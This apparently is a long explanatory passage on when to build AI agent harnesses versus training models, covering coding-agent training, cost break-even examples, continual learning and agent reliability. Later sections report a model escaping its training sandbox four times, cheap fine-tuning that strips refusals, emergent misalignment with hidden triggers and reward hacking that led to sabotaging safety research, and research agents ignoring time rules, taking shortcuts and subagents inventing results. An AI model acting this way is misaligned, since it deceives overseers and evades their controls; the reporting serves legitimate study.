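On bracket-matching problems and Sokoban puzzles, a second model of the same size always did worse than the first model in its harness. Larger models closed the gap, but more data and longer training did not. A same-size model could match a simpler harness on familiar kinds of problem. Longer written reasoning also helped. On 20-step arithmetic problems, the model matched its harness once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

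Gai and colleagues also prove that such a gap must exist for one kind of problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether one-way roads lead from one town to another. In the harness, the model only has to say whether a road runs directly from one given town to another. The harness keeps a list of the towns it has reached and queries the model about roads out of each one, until it finds the destination or has no new towns to try. With N towns, this takes at most N² queries.

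Without the harness, the model has to work out the answer from the whole map. The model has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the route is. Written reasoning adds steps, but the theorem covers only short reasoning, whose length grows with the logarithm of the input size. For 1,000 towns, the map has a million entries and the logarithm is about 20. Within that limit, the model could write 20 tokens times some fixed constant, while the harness could make up to a million queries.

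The proof shows that such short reasoning adds no fundamental power, because there are so few possible texts of that length that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could check them all in parallel. If the model could solve every map, circuits of this kind could solve every problem in the class NL. Most complexity theorists believe that is impossible, and the theorem depends on their being right.

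Frontier models can write far longer reasoning than the theorem allows, so the theorem does not limit them. A coding agent can also write a path-finding program and run it. Malena is a harness in the theorem's sense, because it calls a model repeatedly and keeps its work in files. The theorem helps explain why a loop with outside memory is so useful, but it gives no reason to add a team of agents or a search tree.

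An experiment with competition mathematics suggests that a harness's value depends on how hard the problems are for the model. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% alone and 43.6% in a harness that called it 85 times to write many solutions and repeatedly combine them into new ones. After training on the harness's records, it solved about 36% alone. Training a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap, though a larger model may simply be better at mathematics.

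Gai and colleagues also tried this kind of harness on QED-Nano, a model with 4 billion weights trained specifically to write proofs. The harness brought no clear gain with up to seven calls, but it did with a much larger tree of 40 calls. So a harness that a model no longer needs for one set of problems may still help it with harder ones.

### What training cannot put into the weights

Training can give a model habits such as planning, reading error messages and changing approach when something fails. In the kettle case, a well-trained model lowers the refund to $59 after the payment system rejects $64, even with no instruction about vouchers. A shop that wrote such an instruction for an older model can probably delete it.

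The model can't learn in training that this kettle arrived six days ago, because the delivery happened after training ended. It needs one tool to look up the delivery and another to send the money. Malena did worse without its tool for checking time and hardware, since the number of hours left isn't in a model's weights either.

Permissions and records also have to stay outside the model, however well its developer trained it. The shop's $100 ceiling has to hold even if a customer persuades the agent to make an exception, and its payment log has to be right even if the agent misremembers what it paid.

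The evidence on context management is less clear. Brilliantov and colleagues cut GLM 5.2's context window from a million tokens to 64,000, which forced Malena to compact its conversation about ten times per run. The medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. With a much smaller window, Lewis found large gains from a harness that shortened old results and also stepped in when the agent stalled. A larger window lets an agent work longer before its context has to be shortened, but a long enough task will still fill it.

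A developer can find out which parts of the harness a new model no longer needs by removing them one at a time and rerunning the agent's test cases. Ordinary software tests are not enough. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe a Qwen Code release that used 52% more tokens than the previous one but solved the same share of tasks. Every change had passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not what the agent achieved or how much it cost.

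## When does training a model for the job still pay?

Training a model for one job is still worthwhile when the volume of work is large enough for the savings to cover repeated training, or when no off-the-shelf model is fast enough. Cursor and Cognition, which sell coding agents, and Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, all train their own models from open-weight ones. These models come close to frontier models at lower prices, but most of the evidence comes from the companies' own tests. Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that wouldn't show up in a test of the job itself.

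### Cursor and Cognition

Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining the model, mostly on code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in a copy of its harness with the same tools that customers' agents use. Cursor rewarded correct, concise and well-engineered code and penalized wasted effort.

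Cursor also trained the model to write summaries during compaction. When an attempt succeeded, training reinforced the summaries along with the code. This approach produced fewer errors than a separate compaction prompt and used far fewer tokens. Training can therefore improve a task that the harness usually handles.

Cognition trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-1.7*) and then SWE-2 from Kimi K3. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) gives the reward as R = S − λC, where S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters. If λ were 0.05 per dollar, for example, a $1 success would earn 0.95, a $4 success would earn 0.80, and a $1 failure would earn −0.05. Cognition uses a different λ for each reasoning setting, so one training run produces both a cheap setting and a thorough one.

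Cognition built SWE-2 Flash, a smaller model, from Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that Cognition trained Inkling-Small further on a few trillion tokens of text and code, then used reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's score on its seller's own benchmark.

| Trained model | Benchmark | Base model | Trained model's score | Best general model in the seller's table |
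|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | CursorBench | Kimi K2.5, 36.0% | 61.3% | GPT-5.4, 63.9% |
| SWE-1.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Kimi K2.7, 30.1% | 42.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, 46.5% |
| SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Kimi K3, 44.2% | 50.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% |
| SWE-2 Flash | FrontierCode 2.0 | Inkling-Small, 3.2% | 24.0% | Claude Haiku 5.5, 27.7% |

Gains on public benchmarks can be much smaller. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, but Moonshot had reported 73.0%, so the training added 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which baseline is used. Cursor argues, with some justification, that public benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. The median CursorBench task requires 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests, and its requests are shorter and vaguer. However, Cursor chose both the benchmark and the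 training tasks.

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in much the same way, and its results show how much a comparison can depend on who runs the test. On CursorBench 3.1, Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55 per task, while GPT-5.5 at its high setting scored 62.6% at $3.59. On FrontierCode 1.1, a competitor's benchmark, Pan and colleagues report 25.6% for Composer 2.5 and 43.0% for GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.7, without further training, also beat Composer 2.5, scoring 30.1%.

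The testing company Artificial Analysis provides the best independent evidence. It ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on both time and cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. These rankings support Cursor's claim to offer strong results cheaply, but not a claim to have the best model.

Cognition's price comparison also needs care, because SWE-2's gap to the strongest models depends on the benchmark. SWE-2 came within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 27.3% to Fable's 55.8%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that when a harder version replaced FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. The easier version had understated the strongest models' lead. Specialised training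 may not be the reason SWE-2 fell so far, since several general models fell almost as far.

More training then closed most of that gap, and SWE-2.1 scored 41.3% on the harder benchmark. It has the same base model as SWE-2 but was trained on a wider range of tasks, including science and cybersecurity. Cognition attributes much of the gain in coding to training for general ability and long tasks. Such training is closer to what frontier developers do than to fine-tuning for one narrow job.

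An off-the-shelf model from another developer can also be as good as one trained for the job. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat SWE-2 Flash on four of the eight benchmarks that Cognition lists, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 42.3% to SWE-2 Flash's 20.0%. DeepSeek's model is larger, but a company that wants low prices should compare a trained model with cheap off-the-shelf models as well as expensive ones.

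### Intercom's Fin

Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, used OpenAI's and then Anthropic's models until 2026, when Intercom replaced them with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom trained it on years of customer-service data. VentureBeat reports that the reinforcement learning was based on whether Fin had actually resolved customers' problems.

Apex resolved 73.1% of queries, two points more than Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which tied at 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed 69.6%, according to company figures in Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training*. Fin resolves about 2 million queries a week, which implies roughly 2.7 million attempts, so a two-point lead means about 55,000 more resolved queries every week. The same lead would matter little to most businesses.

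Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* says that Apex also beat frontier models on speed, cost and hallucinations in six months of production tests. Tests on real customers are more relevant than a coding leaderboard, but Intercom ran these tests and sells Apex. It also hasn't named the base model, so outsiders can't tell how much the training added. (Willison complained that Cursor and Cognition also withheld this information when they released Composer 1 and SWE-1.5.) Fin claims 8.6% more confirmed resolutions for Apex 2.0 than for Apex 1.0, and credits both a stronger base model and new training data.

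Most of Fin's progress came before Apex. On the podcast Chain of Thought, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, says Fin's resolution rate rose from 30% to nearly 70%, mainly because Intercom improved how Fin finds and ranks documents and rewrites customers' questions. Some of these steps used small trained models. For example, Intercom built its own model for ranking documents and found that it beat a commercial one.

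Reid's clearest case for fine-tuning is a job that customers never see. Intercom was paying $250,000 a month for a GPT model to write summaries. It fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do the same work and saved almost all of that money. Even a $1 million project would have paid for itself in four or five months.

### A research agent trained on 8,000 tasks

A university group with a small set of tasks can also train a competitive agent. Xie, Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University and Amazon released *QUEST* (2026), a family of open models with 2 to 35 billion weights that search the web and write reports with citations. They trained the models on about 8,000 tasks that other models had generated:

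1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from popular search terms, browsed the web and listed conditions that a good answer should meet. It arranged them in a tree, with broad requirements above and specific checks below.
2. It turned the tree into a question. For questions with checkable answers, GPT-5 wrote a program to score them. For open-ended reports, a model compared each report with a reference.
3. An existing research agent attempted the tasks, and the researchers used its good trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. Before this, they had trained the models to summarise long histories and extract relevant text from web pages.
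4. In reinforcement learning, the models attempted tasks themselves. The reward combined the score from the tree with a check of the facts.

The tree allows partial credit. If a question has ten equally weighted conditions, an answer that meets seven scores higher than one that meets three. Rewarding only fully correct answers would treat the two the same and give the model nothing to learn from.

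The largest QUEST model scored 64.6% on BrowseComp and 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. Xie and colleagues report that it approached or beat closed research agents, including OpenAI's Deep Research, across eight benchmarks. Deep Research dates from early 2025, so beating it does not show that QUEST matches the frontier models of late 2026. To train a cheap agent, the method relied on expensive closed models to create the tasks, write the scoring programs and polish the example reports. A team without access to strong models could not have repeated it in this form.

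### How an adapter works

Cursor changed all of a model's weights, but a company can instead train a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin blocks, B and A, to a frozen block of weights W. For an input x, the adapted block returns Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide explains that A starts with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is therefore zero at first, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before training.

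Training an adapter saves more memory than its small file size suggests, because training software stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* notes that with an adapter, the software keeps these numbers only for the adapter's weights. Running costs can fall too, because many adapters can share one copy of the base model. NVIDIA describes a server that loads the adapter specified in each request. A company with 20 small jobs could train 20 adapters and rent hardware for one model.

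Whether an adapter matches full fine-tuning depends on the type of training and the amount of data. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at very small sizes. That makes sense, since a reward carries much less information than a page of text. In supervised fine-tuning, adapters matched it on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what they could hold. Thinking Machines sells a service for training adapters, so it had an interest in the result.

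Hugging Face's harness adapters, from November 2026, apply the idea to fitting a model to a particular harness. Such an adapter could make a large difference, since the small model that Yu and colleagues trained improved far more in Codex when it had been trained there. The developer can also unload the adapter to get the original model back, which limits the damage that training in one harness can do to performance in others.

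### Counting the tasks needed to break even

A trained model pays for itself once the savings cover the cost of training it. The break-even number of tasks is the training cost divided by the saving per task. The prices in this example are invented.

A support company pays $0.40 per conversation for a frontier model. It could fine-tune a small open-weight model for $60,000, including staff time and data, and run it for $0.10 per conversation. This would save $0.30 per conversation, so the project would break even after 200,000 conversations, or four months at 50,000 conversations a month.

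But the company will want to retrain when a better base model appears. Suppose it does this twice in the first year, at $45,000 each time because it can reuse its data and tests. Monitoring and spare hardware add $5,000 a month. The total for the year is $60,000 + $90,000 + $60,000 = $210,000, which raises the break-even number to 700,000 conversations, or about 58,000 a month. The project seemed to pay for itself in four months, but with these added costs it loses money over the year.

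The frontier model's price may also fall. Cognition reports that moving from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 cut the cost per task on its benchmark by 54%, from $5.84 to $2.68, with a slightly higher score. The same cut would lower the support company's price from $0.40 to $0.184 and its saving to $0.084, so it would need 2.5 million conversations a year to break even.

| Conversations per month | Saved in a year | Result after costs | Result if the frontier price falls by 54% |
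|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $18,000 | −$192,000 | −$205,000 |
| 50,000 | $180,000 | −$30,000 | −$160,000 |
| 500,000 | $1,800,000 | +$1,590,000 | +$294,000 |

Quality can matter as much as price. If staff handle every unresolved conversation at $5 each, a trained model that resolves two percentage points more saves another $0.10 per conversation. At the original prices, the break-even volume then falls to 525,000 conversations a year, or rises to 1.05 million if the trained model resolves two points fewer.

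The example also assumes the frontier model is the only alternative. If an untrained open-weight model could do the job for $0.10, the company would get the whole saving without any training. Better use of a harness can also cut costs. Cognition's Devin Fusion, which uses frontier models to plan and review the work and cheaper models to carry it out, scored about as high as Fable 5.1 alone on the same benchmark and cost $1.43 per task.

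Coding models may need retraining more than twice a year. Cognition released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026. By the time it released SWE-2 on 10 September, Kimi K3 without fine-tuning was ahead of SWE-1.7 on Cognition's own benchmark, by 44.2% to 42.0%. SWE-2 Flash and SWE-2.1 followed in November. A company can skip a round of retraining if its old model is still good enough, but a seller of coding agents competes with everyone who has the newer model.

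Cursor found another way to keep up when SpaceX bought it in August 2026. The purchase gave Cursor access to far more processors, and the two companies now build models together, starting with Grok 4.5, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November, and the new product keeps Cursor's harness, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

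### Forgetting and new habits

Training a model for one job can make it worse at others. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* recalls an example from Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped invent the standard recipe for fine-tuning language models. Code Llama got better at programming but worse at everything else, because Meta's further training used almost nothing but code. Mixing in general text reduces the loss. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that adapters also preserved a model's other abilities better than full fine-tuning did, but learned less of the new subject.

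Reinforcement learning tends to produce odd behaviour. During training, Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at times it ignored every tool except the command line. Cursor watched for this and occasionally added rewards to correct it. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a model that overthought and checked its work too often. Users made a similar complaint about SWE-1.7, which took a median of 48 steps before its first real edit, compared with 18 for SWE-2 at its medium setting.

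Training can also give a model abilities that its developer then has to contain. SWE-2.1 scored 80.0% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can attack software, and SWE-2 scored 36.1%. Cognition regularly tested whether the model could break out of its isolated training environment. The model found new ways out four times, even though engineers had already searched for weaknesses. Cognition released it with safeguards against the most harmful uses.

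### Weakened refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning can undo this cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened refusals, but less. A shop that fine-tunes a model on old refund conversations could therefore weaken its refusals unintentionally.

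Training can also strengthen refusals. Cognition found that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns, so it trained SWE-1.7 to be more cautious. Cognition reports that in one surveillance scenario, Kimi complied in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Eight attempts at one scenario are little evidence of how the model behaves in others, but they show that a company building on another developer's weights inherits that developer's choices about what to refuse.

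### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can change how a model behaves on subjects the training never touched. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The examples were otherwise unobjectionable. They asked the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

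Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce misaligned answers, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not the cause. The model seems to have learned something broader from the deception, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms its users. In another version, the training data contained flawed code only where the user's message included a certain trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would have missed them.

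Other groups have since reproduced the effect with different data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. Training a very small adapter was enough to cause it, so training only an adapter does not prevent it.

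These datasets were designed to be harmful, and few companies would train on them deliberately. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studies training closer to what Cursor and Cognition do. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments where such cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model was also more likely to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

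In that study, closing the loopholes in the tasks prevented the problem, and more varied safety training reduced it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting stopped most of the broader misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Similarly, in the experiment with the security class, permission changed what the model learned from the same code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore an affected model's behaviour.

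A company that trains its own model can check its data and close loopholes in its tasks. Pan and colleagues describe closing such loopholes for SWE-1.7. The company also has to test the finished model on subjects outside the job, which takes money and skill that the break-even example left out.

### Jobs that favour training

Request volume matters most, because it also supplies the training signal. Arize describes a model behind Cursor's code suggestions that handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Cursor recorded which suggestions programmers accepted and could train on fresh data within two hours. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Arize says around 1% of companies train like this, but that figure is more a marketing claim than a measurement, and Arize sells tools to the other 99%.

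The score has to measure what the company wants. If the refund shop rewarded its agent for every conversation that ended without help from staff, training would favour answers that made customers give up as well as good answers. A score based on checking the payment records would be harder for the agent to game.

The task also has to stay stable long enough to recoup the cost of training. Intercom's summaries are a good example, since the standard for a good summary will probably be the same next year. A returns policy that changes every month belongs in the context window, where the shop can edit it in a minute.

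Tight limits on time can justify training even when the savings are small. Cognition wanted to find bugs while a programmer was still editing the code, but reports that the frontier models that were good enough were too slow and expensive, so it trained an open-weight model for that task alone. Phone support also needs fast responses because callers notice every pause. Compare the Cloud's *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model* reports that a specially trained model cut response times by 0.43 seconds and raised resolutions by 24.5%, though only compared with Fin's previous phone product. Speed may be worth much less in written support, where Reid found that slower answers increased Fin's resolution rate.

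A company whose data must stay in-house can't use most closed models, but that alone doesn't justify training, because the company can run an open-weight model instead. Training is worth considering if the models that fit on the company's own hardware aren't good enough as they are. Xie and colleagues suggest their models with 2 and 4 billion parameters for biomedical and legal research where data must stay in-house.

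The refund shop has a fairly stable task and a reliable score, and its customers can wait a few seconds for a reply. But with only a few thousand conversations a month, it would lose money on training at any of the prices in the example.

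## What can developers not fix from outside the model?

Developers working outside a model can give it facts, tools, checks and limits, but they cannot update its weights from experience. They also have little influence over its judgement on open-ended work or the habits it got from training. The supplier decides how long the model stays available, which requests it refuses and what it costs. A good harness makes up for much of this, but mainly on work that software can check.

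### Learning on the job

The model's weights stay fixed during use, so an agent can carry experience from one job to the next only as text, such as notes, retrieved documents or records of earlier attempts. Text works well for facts, like the rule that a voucher reduces a refund, but less well for skills that people find hard to describe.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that models can't do much office work because they don't learn from experience on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A human editor who starts at that level improves by noticing what the audience likes, but a model doesn't, and the user can only keep rewriting the prompt. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until the first mistake, then sending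 the student away and giving written notes to the next one.

Patel accepts that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next ones improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarising the session through compaction didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that had taken work to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

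Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks. He thought other weaknesses, such as getting confused or being poor agents, held models back on most useful work. In his view, reinforcement learning differs from human learning in degree, since models need more examples and are worse at telling whether they did well. But fine-tuning is little help to customers of closed models, many of whom can no longer do it.

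Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes the more practical point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the setup is done. This answer works well for a stable job like refunds, where the shop can improve its instructions once and use them thousands of times, but less well for an editor whose audience keeps changing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reply when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He said users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code. He compared reading a million tokens to days or weeks of human learning. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. Few other jobs have such a complete record, and nobody has written down most of what a video editor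 knows about an audience.

They also disagree about timing. Amodei saw a good chance that within a year or two developers would solve continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. Patel had pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which would make little sense if a human-like learner were close. Patel expected early versions of continual learning in 2026 and human-level learning only after another 5 to 10 years.

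### What agents learned from experience in 2026

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents improve with experience when their weights stay fixed. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

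Each system was tested with and without its memory of earlier questions, and its gain was reported as a share of the possible improvement. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window and no special memory software, gained 25.4%.

In tests with GPT-5.4 by Asawa and colleagues, plain history gained 20.1% and Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories, gained 20.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much as plain history. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. Memory sometimes did harm, because agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

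*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests longer professional work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five related assignments, and the agent has to pass one to reach the next. Agents could keep notes and procedures from one assignment to another, but their weights did not change. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it got feedback and a second try after each failure. These scores are weaker evidence about learning than Asawa and colleagues' comparison, because even a perfect learner would fail assignments that were too hard for it.

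Neither benchmark shows whether changing the weights would have helped. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning through context with learning through weights on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. For the first, the agent kept successful earlier attempts in its context window. For the second, it updated an adapter by reinforcement learning as it worked. The agent worked through 109 tasks in four settings, and the researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it. The table shows average success rates over five task orders.

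| How the agent learns | One software project | File-handling apps | Simulated laboratory | One database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context only | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Learning through context raised the average by 20.6 points, and training added only 2.2 more, which could be chance. On tasks like these, a customer who can't change the weights may lose little. But this answers Patel only for some kinds of work, because the agent made 16 attempts at a time and a program graded every one, whereas nobody can automatically grade whether a clip will suit an audience. The best way of learning may also differ for a much larger model.

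With earlier solutions to copy from, the agent increasingly submitted corrected database queries without running them first, and it submitted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. A developer who can't train the model could try to get the same result by having the harness reject any query the agent hasn't run, though Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test this.

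### Reliability over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only about 37% of its 100-step jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), if the steps are independent and a single error ruins the job. To finish 90% of them, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

Real agents don't meet those conditions. In the kettle case, the agent requested $64, the payment system rejected the request, and the agent corrected the error in the next step. When a later step can repair an earlier one, the steps aren't independent and an error doesn't have to end the job. The table shows how much this can matter, using invented figures with an average risk of 1% per step.

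| Situation | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Any error ruins the job | 37% |
| A check catches 90% of errors, and the agent tries the step once more | 90% |
| The same check, but half of the errors it catches happen again on the second try | 57% |
| No checks, but all the risk falls on one job in ten | 90% |

In the second row, the check misses a tenth of the errors, which leaves a risk of 0.1% per step. A second failure on the same step adds another 0.009%. In the third row, half of the errors come from gaps in the model's understanding, so retrying doesn't help. The check still finds them, so the harness could pass those jobs to a person.

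The result in the last row doesn't depend on the agent recovering from errors. If nine jobs in ten are easy and the tenth has a 10% risk of failure at every step, the average risk is still 1%, but nearly all the failures happen on the hard jobs. A developer who knows only the average success rate per step therefore can't work out how many jobs an agent will finish.

Dependence between steps can also make things worse. If an agent picks the wrong customer at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person. Long jobs can also make errors more frequent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents rules about paper length and exploration time. The agents acknowledged the time rules early on but later ignored them.

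In the same study, subagents invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before they reached the final draft. The researchers could count only the cases they found.

The *Continual Learning Exam* shows how errors compound when an agent can't continue after a failure. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five about 24% of the time and pass about 46% of all assignments. The best system's results were close to both figures. Its actual chances probably varied from task to task, but a completion rate this low doesn't require a low chance on any single assignment.

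Developers can fix a lot of a model's unreliability from outside if software can recognise the error and someone can still undo it. For example, a shop can check a refund against the order before sending the money, but it can't take back an email that promised $640 to the wrong customer.

### Judgement on open-ended work

Some work has no test that a harness could run. Kirgis and colleagues studied such work by giving agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is being used on data unlike the data it was built for. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

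The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU credits. The agents handled all the engineering steps. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. But both original authors rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas that the authors found reasonable, then gave them up after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals for detecting unfamiliar data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed, which one of the authors called a huge leap.

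More time or feedback would probably not have rescued these papers. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The harness included a reviewing subagent that read the drafts about fifteen times. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they didn't recognise that they needed to start again.

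Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to see whether OpenClaw was the problem. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it ran weak experiments, produced nothing new, and spent its whole model budget in just over two days. Before the main runs, they had also asked Claude Fable 5 to repair the harness, using the records of two pilot runs. The model gave too much weight to a single example and swapped rules throughout the harness without addressing the main problems. Automatic improvement has worked better on benchmarks, where every edit gets a score, than on research, which has no such score. The model doing the repairs also needed the same kind of judgement that the agents lacked.

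Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. Newer models have also come out since, and they may not have all the same failures. But bias alone doesn't easily explain the contrast with engineering. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers gave an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a similar setup, and it built and released an iPhone app on its own.

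A company can still use such agents for open-ended work if a person makes the main decisions. A researcher who read the early results could have told the agent to find better data or try another idea, and left the engineering to the agent. This takes expert time, which the company had often hoped to save.

### Conduct that comes from training

Models also differ in how often they take shortcuts. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts and the Claude models in about 1%. A gap that wide probably comes from training. Liu and Han responded by cutting off the agents' internet access, which left the models themselves unchanged.

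Instructions alone may not remove a model's habit. In pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues saw agents commit to an approach too soon, so they told the later agents to explore for a minimum time. The harness also blocked the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, though a subagent could lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still settled on an approach too early.

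A harness can deal with some habits more firmly. In the Codex run, the harness put the agent back to work whenever it stopped with time and money left, and the agent used up its model budget. The paper still had many of the same faults. Customers can only add instructions and checks, while the supplier can also retrain the model.

Checks can also fill gaps in an agent's reports. When an agent tries to open a missing file, the harness carries out the call and receives the error, so it can add the error to the final report even if the model leaves it out. The harness can't add an obstacle that appears only in the model's reasoning, such as a doubt about whether the customer's photograph shows the right kettle.

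Developers need firmer control over a model's actions than over its reports. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but a limit in code, like the shop's $100 ceiling, still applies if the model misreads the policy, is tricked by a customer's message or takes a shortcut.

For this reason, permissions belong in the harness and the systems behind it. The agent should have access only to what the job requires and should not be able to change its own permissions or delete its logs. Irreversible actions may also need a person's approval. An agent's access codes should be narrow in scope and expire quickly. One of Kirgis and colleagues' agents saved an access code in its project files, where anyone who could open them could have found it.

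Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions good. A shop's agent that may refund up to $100 can still refund $59 to a customer who isn't entitled to it. The shop has to find such mistakes by checking a sample of cases.

### Depending on a supplier

A customer of a closed model also depends on another company's decisions. OpenAI publishes minimum notice periods for retiring models, though it may give less notice for safety or legal reasons.

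| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
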